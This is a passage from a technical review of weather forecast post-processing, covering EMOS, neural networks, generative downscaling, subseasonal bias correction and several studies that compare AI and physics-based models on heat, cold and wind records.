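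The networks improved on ModelMIX mainly in resolution, meaning that they separated windy cases from calm ones better. Recalibrating ModelMIX's probabilities could not have achieved this. But the gain was small compared with the improvement of either method over the raw ensemble.

Every method improved less on the raw ensemble at higher thresholds, though the ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same. The regression network and the quantile network performed almost equally well even at those thresholds, so a more flexible distribution helped little. Primo and colleagues caution that scores at the highest thresholds are based on few events, so the study supports using networks for moderate gusts but is much weaker evidence about severe gales.

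The ranking of methods also depends on the task. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, compared EMOS and boosted EMOS with three kinds of neural network on two-day forecasts for Germany. The methods used either the basic EMOS predictors or more than 40, and the test covered both stations used in training and stations left out of it. No method was best on every score for both temperature and wind at both kinds of station.

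### Whole fields and generated detail

A separate random forest for each grid point takes a lot of memory and can give neighbouring points inconsistent forecasts. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) instead treats the rain forecast as an image. A U-Net slides small filters over the map, shrinks it to capture the large-scale pattern, then enlarges it to restore the detail. The prediction at one place can therefore use a rain band that the weather model has put 50 km away. The output is a separate distribution for each grid point, so estimating the chance of heavy rain in two valleys at once still requires another step, such as ensemble copula coupling.

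Some field networks avoid that step by correcting the ensemble members themselves. PoET, which Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, combines a U-Net with a component that compares all members before correcting each one. Their version has about 27 million adjustable parameters, compared with four coefficients in EMOS.

A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out local peaks. Generative models add detail back at random, in patterns learned from past fields, so they can produce many possible fields for the same forecast.

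Lee (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System*, measured the effect of adding a generative model to a downscaling network over the Korean Peninsula. The network turned coarse ERA5 fields into 1.5 km maps of temperature and wind, and the generative model then added detail. Adding the generative model reduced the bias and made the maps more variable, but it increased the root-mean-square error and lowered the spatial correlation. For heat above the 99th percentile, it increased the share of events detected. It also raised the critical success index, which divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so the extra false alarms did not cancel the benefit of the extra hits.

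The generative step is a more realistic form of von Storch's added noise, so a larger average error is expected. Like that noise, it is better suited to producing many maps, so that a forecaster can count how many show each place above 33 °C.

Lee then applied the system, without further training, to forecasts up to 12 days ahead from AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model. This is a form of perfect prognosis, so errors in the AIFS forecasts carry over into its output. During a heatwave in July 2026, the generative maps detected temperatures of 33 °C or more at 47 Korean stations better than AIFS did, but again with a larger average error. Their temperature errors were smaller than those of the first network alone. A single heatwave, chosen because it was hot, favours the more variable forecast, so the results above the 99th percentile are better evidence.

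### Two to six weeks ahead

Beyond two weeks, the signal is weak almost everywhere. Guan and colleagues developed Probabilistic Bias Correction for this range, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. The method corrects the probability of each range of values directly, for weekly averages or totals on a global grid with a spacing of 1.5 degrees:

1. Count the share of ensemble members below each of several climatological thresholds.
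2. Subtract the average error of that share at the same time of year over the past 20 years. If the ensemble has given heavy rain 12% on average and it occurred 5% of the time, a forecast of 20% becomes 13%.
3. Separately, regress past outcomes, coded as 0 or 1, on the forecast share, the long-term frequency and two recent observed outcomes.
4. Average the two results, after making sure that they form a valid distribution.

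Guan and colleagues call this machine learning, but both corrections are simple and mostly linear. They refit them every day.

The test for extremes used 20 ranges and scored the top and bottom 5%. In forecasts three weeks ahead for 2016 to 2024, the Brier skill score for the hottest 5% of weeks rose from 0.07 with ECMWF's usual correction to about 0.11. The score for the highest 5% of pressure values rose from 0.05 to 0.07, and forecasts of extreme rain went from little or no skill to positive skill. A score of 0.11 is still low. If the probabilities are calibrated, it means they vary around their 5% average with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

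ECMWF's usual correction counts an ensemble member as extreme if it exceeds the model's own 95th percentile instead of the observed one, which amounts to quantile mapping. In forecasts of ordinary weather, it turned negative skill for temperature and pressure into positive skill, because the bias there was large. For rain, where the signal is weaker, it reduced the raw forecast's skill from about 0.02 to almost zero, while Probabilistic Bias Correction roughly tripled the raw skill. The regression in Probabilistic Bias Correction uses the dates, so it can give an uninformative forecast little weight and fall back on the long-term frequency.

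Guan and colleagues also examined about 2,400 floods. In large areas around them, the usual correction cut the skill of heavy-rain forecasts from 0.04–0.06 to near zero, while theirs raised it by 76 to 92%. In Ellyn Lapointe's Gizmodo article *Forget the 10-Day Forecast* (2026), excerpted by MIT News, study co-author Judah Cohen says that earlier bias corrections made forecasts of extreme weather worse. The flood results fit that statement, but they cover only weeks when floods occurred, which favours any method that gives heavy rain more probability, so the scores over all weeks are safer evidence.

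A live test, in which nobody could tune the forecasts with hindsight, supports the general result. In ECMWF's forecasting competition for September to November 2025, a system built on the method came first for temperature, rain and pressure at both lead times, ahead of 34 teams. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, reports that the method doubled forecasting accuracy. In the paper, what doubled was the average skill of ECMWF's AI model, which rose from 0.03 to about 0.06.

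None of this tests the correction on record-breaking weather. The top range starts at a threshold reached in 1 week in 20, and the method does not estimate how far the weather will exceed that threshold.

### When a weak signal is within reach

Machine learning can strengthen a weak signal in two ways. The simpler way is to use a predictor that carries the missing information, such as solar radiation for evening gusts or last week's rain for a forecast three weeks ahead, though linear methods can often do this too. The other is to find a combination of predictors that are informative only when used together.

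Suppose severe gusts usually need both strong wind aloft and unstable air, and each condition holds on half of days, independently of the other. The chance of a severe gust is 3.7% when both hold and 0.1% otherwise, or 1% overall.

| Conditions | True chance | Best additive linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Only one | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 0.1% | −0.8% |

The linear fit underestimates the probability of a severe gust when both conditions hold and overestimates it by a factor of ten when only one does. A tree or a network can learn the true pattern if the archive contains enough cases. In 1,000 days, about 250 have both conditions and nine of those have a severe gust, which is just about enough.

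With five yes-or-no predictors instead of two, there are 32 combinations. If all are equally common, each occurs on about 31 of the 1,000 days and has an average of 0.3 severe gusts. Most combinations have no events, and a flexible method will easily fit a spurious pattern to the few that do. Pooling stations helps only to the extent that it adds separate storms, and the average CRPS may not reveal the problem.

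If no predictor separates the severe days from the others, even the best network can only forecast their base rate, say 1%, every day. A forecaster can find out what would help by fitting a linear method and a network, each with few predictors and with many, and testing all four versions on storms kept out of the training. If adding predictors brings most of the gain, boosted EMOS may be enough. If only the network with many predictors improves, a combination of predictors probably matters. If no version improves the resolution for the rare event, the archive may be too short or the predictors may lack the signal, and a larger network will not fix either problem.

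## Heat records and the comparison with AI weather models

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and produce forecasts directly. They are an alternative to statistically corrected physics-based forecasts, but they also make systematic errors, so forecasters can post-process their output too. Heat records are a severe test of AI forecasts, with or without post-processing, because a small change in the forecast distribution can multiply the probability of a record.

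### What EMOS did to heat records in 2022

Wang and colleagues studied forecasts of daily maximum temperature over land, made one to seven days ahead, from mid-March to the end of December 2022. They used a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km at the equator) and treated the ERA5 reanalysis as truth. For the two ensembles, they refitted EMOS every day to the forecasts of about the previous 60 days, pooling each grid cell with its neighbours on land. The third system, Pangu-Weather, is an AI model from Huawei that gives a single forecast. Its EMOS version in the table uses fixed coefficients estimated from 2018 to 2020 data.

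| Forecast | CRPS (°C) | Brier score for records (× 10⁻⁴) | AUC for records | Forecast-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.023 | 28.2 | 0.980 | 1.09 |
| ECMWF ensemble, EMOS | 0.815 | 30.0 | 0.989 | 2.81 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.964 | 25.0 | 0.986 | 0.37 |
| WeatherNext 2, EMOS | 0.687 | 23.8 | 0.992 | 1.97 |
| Pangu-Weather, raw | 1.163 | 29.7 | 0.978 | 0.67 |
| Pangu-Weather, EMOS | 0.793 | 24.3 | 0.980 | 1.85 |
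| Pangu-Weather, STAC | 0.746 | 21.2 | 0.983 | 1.07 |

EMOS cut the CRPS of the ECMWF ensemble by a fifth, but the corrected probabilities of a record added up to 2.8 times the number of records that occurred. The Brier score for records got 6% worse. The AUC rose, so the corrected forecast ranked the cases better than the raw one, and the Brier score worsened because the probabilities were too high. After correction, WeatherNext 2 went from forecasting about a third of the observed number of records to twice the observed number, though its Brier score improved by 5%.

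The CRPS can improve while this happens because only about 3 in every 1,000 cases are records. Adding half a percentage point to the record probability in every case would raise the ECMWF ratio from 1.09 to about 2.7 but barely change the CRPS. It would add only about 0.3 to the Brier score in the table's units, whereas the actual increase was 1.8, despite the better ranking. This suggests that EMOS concentrated much of the excess probability on a limited number of days, making the record probability on those days far too high.

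The surplus grows as the threshold rises. The last two thresholds in the next table are 0.5 and 1 local standard deviations above the old record.

| Threshold | Cases observed | ECMWF, EMOS | WeatherNext 2, EMOS | Pangu-Weather, EMOS | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 307,394 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.98 |
| Old record | 42,007 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| Record + 0.5 | 6,106 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.02 |
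| Record + 1 | 654 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 0.91 |

Several faults can produce this pattern. If a normal distribution is 20% too wide, it gives 2.1 times the true chance of passing a threshold two standard deviations above the mean, 4.6 times at three and 14 times at four. If its spread is right but its centre is half a standard deviation too warm, the ratios of forecast to true chance are 2.9, 4.6 and 7.3, so the two faults can't be distinguished at three standard deviations alone. The ratio would also rise with the threshold if the true distribution had a shorter tail than the normal.

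Wang and colleagues leave the cause open. In a side experiment, they trained a version of STAC, their neural network, to predict a normal distribution. Its ratio for records was 1.06, which suggests that a normal distribution does not by itself produce a large surplus. However, they trained this version only once, and STAC differs from EMOS in many other ways. A cleaner test would keep the centre and spread from EMOS and change only the shape of the distribution.

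### A network built for the tail, and a simpler rival

STAC (spatially conditioned tail-aware calibration) generates 50 possible temperature maps from Pangu-Weather's single forecast. Its predictors include earlier forecasts for the same day, the state of the land surface at the start of the forecast, and the local climate. Its training loss combines the CRPS, a second CRPS that emphasises the tail, and a score for spatial patterns.

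STAC is most fairly compared with the fixed EMOS, because both correct Pangu-Weather and are trained on data from 2018 to 2020. STAC lowered the Brier score for records from 24.3 to 21.2. Nearly all of the gain came from giving less probability to days that did not break a record. On record-breaking days, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test on 2020, the ratio was 1.03 for STAC and 1.83 for the fixed EMOS, so the result does not depend on the summer of 2022 alone.

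The tail emphasis in training mattered mainly at long lead times. Without it, the ratio eight to ten days ahead was 1.34 instead of 1.09, though the Brier score did not clearly change. STAC's weakness at that range was ranking the cases. Its AUC of 0.889 was lower than those of WeatherNext 2 with EMOS and even the raw WeatherNext 2 (0.945) and raw ECMWF (0.930) ensembles. A likely reason is that STAC starts from a model that produces a single forecast, while each ensemble contains at least 50. The comparison cannot confirm this because the systems also differ in other ways.

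A much simpler method matched STAC on records. Wang and colleagues applied an isotonic map to the record probabilities from WeatherNext 2 with EMOS and got a Brier score of 21.0, against 21.2 for STAC, a difference well within the uncertainty. A service that needs only the chance of a record could therefore use EMOS with the same kind of isotonic map. STAC also covers other temperatures, but its code and trained weights are not public, so another forecasting centre could not adopt it as it stands.

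### A second study of the same year

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues also examined heat records in 2022 and judged EMOS more favorably. Three days ahead, EMOS improved the Brier score for records by 14% over the raw ECMWF ensemble. The improvement was 24% with uncorrected WeatherNext 2 and 21% with WeatherGen, an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The table compares the two studies, and all ratios are forecast divided by observed.

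| | Wang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for records, raw ECMWF | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| Ratio, ECMWF with EMOS | 2.81 | 1.39 |
| Ratio, raw WeatherNext 2 | 0.37 | 1.03 |
| Effect of EMOS on ECMWF's record Brier score | 6% worse | 14% better |
| Temperature forecast | Daily maximum, days 1 to 7 | Value at a fixed hour, 72 hours ahead |
| Data treated as truth | ERA5 | Starting fields of HRES |
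| Grid | 1.5 degrees | 0.25 degrees |
| Training data for EMOS | About the previous 60 days | 2018 and 2019 |

HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution run. Like ERA5, its starting fields are a model's best estimate of the weather, but they come from a newer model version with a much finer grid.

The time of day probably explains part of the disagreement about the raw ECMWF ensemble, which gave heat extremes too little probability mainly at night and was much better calibrated by day. All of Wessel's forecasts start at midnight UTC, so a 72-hour forecast is also for midnight UTC, when most of the world's land is in darkness. Wang and colleagues used daily maximums, which usually occur by day, so they mostly tested the ensemble when it was better calibrated.

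The choice of reference dataset matters more for WeatherNext 2. In the last stage of training, Google DeepMind adjusted this model to the HRES starting fields, which are cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and over South and East Asia. When Wessel and colleagues scored it against ERA5, its ensemble had far too little spread. The cooler fields and the narrow spread would both make it forecast too few of the heat records in ERA5.

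The choice of grid can change which dataset has more records. On the fine grid, the HRES fields contained 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, with 317,268 in both. On the 1.5-degree grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues found fewer records in the HRES fields than in ERA5. Many of the extra HRES records lie in mountains and along coasts, and averaging over a large grid box probably removes them. Wessel and colleagues tested the effect of the reference data separately, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the grid separately, so how much of the disagreement is due to the grid is unknown.

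In both studies, EMOS gives records too much probability. It improved the Brier score in Wessel's study because the raw ensemble gave records too little probability, so raising it helped even though EMOS went too far. It worsened the score in Wang's study because the raw ensemble's total was already about right, so the same kind of correction could only overshoot. Before applying EMOS to records, it is therefore worth calculating the ratio for the raw forecasts, using the same observations that will be used to evaluate the corrected ones.

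The results behind these averages also vary widely by region. In Wessel's comparison, EMOS improved the Brier score for heat extremes by only 2 to 3% in Africa, but it did as well as the AI models for records in South America. During the European heatwave, on 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, both the raw ECMWF forecasts and the EMOS version were too low at every lead time shown, even though EMOS tends to over-forecast records.

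### The case against AI models on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about AI models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that give single forecasts. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the test covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events.

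The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that AI models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The release suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data, borrowing training methods from extreme value statistics, and combining AI with physics.

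Case studies had produced mixed results. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES but made larger errors in intensity than operational physics-based forecasts. The AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. This inconsistency is a good reason to test thousands of events together, as the 2026 paper did.

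Three groups replied in the same year, mainly objecting that the comparison mixed two types of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so each predicts roughly the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts a single physically possible outcome with its full variability. Evaluating only the days when a record was broken therefore favours HRES, another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

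HRES still beat the AI models when Zhang and colleagues scored all the models against ECMWF's analyses. This weakens another objection, that the main analysis scored HRES against ECMWF's own analyses but the AI models against ERA5.

### How much a single AI forecast reveals

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in forecast type by applying the same correction to every model. They used isotonic distributional regression to turn each single forecast into a full distribution, then compared the models' threshold-weighted CRPS over all days of 2020 in the study period, whether or not a record was set.

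GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time and for every type of monthly record in temperature, wind, pressure and rain. A forecast of 36 °C before a 40 °C record is too low, but if 36 °C is unusually high for that model, a statistical correction can still reveal the danger. The AI forecasts evidently contained this kind of information.

The result measures potential skill, because the correction was fitted to the same days it was tested on, including the record-setting days of 2020. A correction of this type gives zero probability to anything above the highest outcome in its training data, so it would lose part of that benefit in real use. When Biegert and colleagues fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES stayed largely the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and actual scores generally widened at more extreme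 thresholds.

Biegert and colleagues also summarise a parallel study of 2022, in which all the models started from the same analyses and were verified against the same data. HRES did best when only days with records were scored. With the common correction and all days included, HRES was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. The differences in ranking came mainly from miscalibration and less from discrimination. Because post-processing can correct miscalibration, this finding suggests that a raw AI forecast is a poor warning on its own but a good input to post-processing.

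### When the ranking changes with the truth

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. They used ERA5 to select the records, then measured the errors of the same forecasts in those cases against two reference datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the forecasts two days ahead.

| Forecast | Heat records, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, against HRES fields (°C) | Wind records, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, against HRES fields (m/s) |
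|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES is the worst of the four models at forecasting heat records when judged against ERA5, and the best when judged against its own starting fields. The same reversal appears in the errors over all days, so it is not limited to records. The three AI models were trained on ERA5, and they beat HRES on heat records only when ERA5 is the reference. Claims that one type of model forecasts heat records better are therefore hard to interpret unless the reference is stated.

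For wind, HRES has the smallest error in both columns. Its error was also the smallest at longer lead times and when the HRES fields were used to identify the records. This is the strongest support for Zhang's conclusion, but it also depends on choosing days by outcome. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead chose cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5. The results were mixed when measured against the HRES fields.

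### AI ensembles beyond the record

An ensemble avoids the problem of forecast type, because it can give a record some probability even when its average stays below the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast) with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022. They scored all cases over land and used ERA5 as the main reference.

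Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles lowered the threshold-weighted CRPS for heat records by 18 to 34% relative to the ECMWF ensemble. Ten days ahead, the gain was 2 to 10%. The gain was larger for temperatures far above the old record, reaching 55 to 62% at two standard deviations above it in the two-day forecasts. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and the ECMWF ensemble forecast them 8.3 times as often as they occurred, so most of the gain came from avoiding its false alarms. Even with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred.

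Cold records are better evidence that AI ensembles can forecast extremes that occur. In the 203 observed cases of cold at least two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for ECMWF. WeatherNext 2 had slightly more false-alarm loss, but its overall score was still 41% better.

The heat results again depend on the reference. Against the HRES fields, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than ECMWF at the old record, though most regained an advantage at temperatures further above it. Using observations from 5,778 weather stations, which are independent of both models, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records over the raw ECMWF ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

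The AI results were weaker for wind. Two days ahead, three of the four ensembles beat ECMWF by 16 to 19% at the old record, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations above the record, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 21% worse than ECMWF's and a forecast-to-observed ratio of 5.3.

The replies are more convincing on heat. Zhang's finding still matters to anyone who uses a single AI forecast without correction, because the forecast temperature will usually be too low on a record-hot day. But the finding does not show that AI ensembles fail on record-breaking events, and they mostly do better on heat than the 2022 ECMWF ensemble. The question is still open for wind, and none of these studies tested AI ensembles on record rain. ECMWF has since refined its ensemble's grid, and WeatherNext 3 has succeeded WeatherNext 2.

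### Raw AI against corrected physics

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), the benchmark that supplied the forecasts for most of these studies, recommends comparing AI models with post-processed physics-based forecasts. AI models learn directly from reanalyses or analyses, so they partly correct their own biases during training, a correction that raw physics-based forecasts lack. *WeatherBench 2* also cites earlier work in which post-processing improved the CRPS by up to 20%.

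The result of that comparison also depends on which dataset is used as the truth. Against the HRES fields, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the overall CRPS by 25% over the raw ECMWF ensemble, while EMOS improved it by 14%. When they trained EMOS on ERA5 and used ERA5 as the truth, the ECMWF ensemble with EMOS beat both operational AI models. In Wang's table, which also uses ERA5 as the truth, ECMWF with EMOS scores 0.815 °C and beats raw WeatherNext 2, which scores 0.964 °C.

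A statistical correction also depends on the reference data used to fit it. Wessel and colleagues trained EMOS on HRES fields, and it did no better than the raw ensemble when they evaluated it against ERA5. Forecasters should therefore fit the correction to the observations that users care about. For a town's heat warning, those are thermometer readings, which raw grid-cell forecasts predict poorly. At weather stations, 50 to 52% of heat records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. On the grid, WeatherNext 2 missed only 9 to 17% of records.

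### What post-processing adds to AI output

The best CRPS in Wang's table belongs to WeatherNext 2 with EMOS, so a good AI ensemble still gains from a simple correction. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, found much the same with an existing operational system. They took IMPROVER, which Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses for physics-based models, and applied it without any changes to the single forecast from AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. The main steps were:

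1. Subtract the average error of the past 30 days at each grid point and lead time.
2. Turn the single forecast into rough probabilities. A value just above a threshold counts as a little more than an even chance of exceeding it, and a value far above counts as near certainty.
3. Compare past probabilities with observed frequencies and adjust the new ones to match.

At 569 stations from April to July 2024, the correction improved AIFS forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind about as much as it improved those from HRES and the ECMWF ensemble. In some cases the corrected forecast was as accurate as an uncorrected forecast with a lead time a few days shorter. The correction also restored realistic terrain effects, which the smooth AIFS maps lacked.

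Combining the corrected forecasts helped further, and a weighted average of all three was significantly better than one without AIFS, even where AIFS was not the most accurate. Adding an AI model to such an average is a low-risk way for a weather service to start using one. But the test covered less than four months, without a summer, and its highest thresholds were near the 90th percentile, so it gives no evidence about record heat. A 30-day training window would also contain very few extremes.

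Correction also narrows the gap when the AI model is the weaker one. In the station wind forecasts from late 2025, Kocsis and Baran found that the raw AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Both raw ensembles did worse than a forecast made from the latest 50 observations at each station. After EMOS, both beat that forecast up to 11 days ahead. The physics-based ensemble was then significantly better than the AI ensemble only in the first four days and on day 15.

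Post-processing can also predict quantities that an AI model does not forecast. In *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025), Leclerc, Koch and colleagues used Pangu-Weather to forecast thunderstorm gusts in five groups of Swiss stations, up to three days ahead. Pangu-Weather does not forecast gusts, and its grid of about 28 km is too coarse to show single thunderstorms. Leclerc and colleagues therefore predicted a generalised extreme value distribution of gusts from four fields that the model does forecast: wind near the ground, wind about 1.5 km up, temperature, and the height of a pressure surface.

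The best method was a neural network that processes these fields as maps. To measure what Pangu-Weather contributed, Leclerc and colleagues also trained the same methods on only the weather at the start of the forecast. On a skill scale where 0 means no better than forecasting the long-term distribution of gusts, the networks that used Pangu-Weather scored 44% higher on average in the first six hours, 84% higher from six to 24 hours, and about three times as high from one to three days. Much of the skill therefore came from the AI forecast, which post-processing converted into gusts.

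The network also beat the Swiss weather service's regional ensemble, but that ensemble was uncorrected, so part of the lead may come from post-processing alone. The test used only days on which a thunderstorm occurred, which a forecaster would not know in advance. The network's skill was higher for gusts above 20.2 m/s (73 km/h) than for moderate ones, but Leclerc and colleagues sorted the cases by observed gust, which can favour forecasts that exaggerate. Such a system would need testing on all days, including those when it forecast a violent gust and the air stayed calm, before a weather service could rely on it for warnings.
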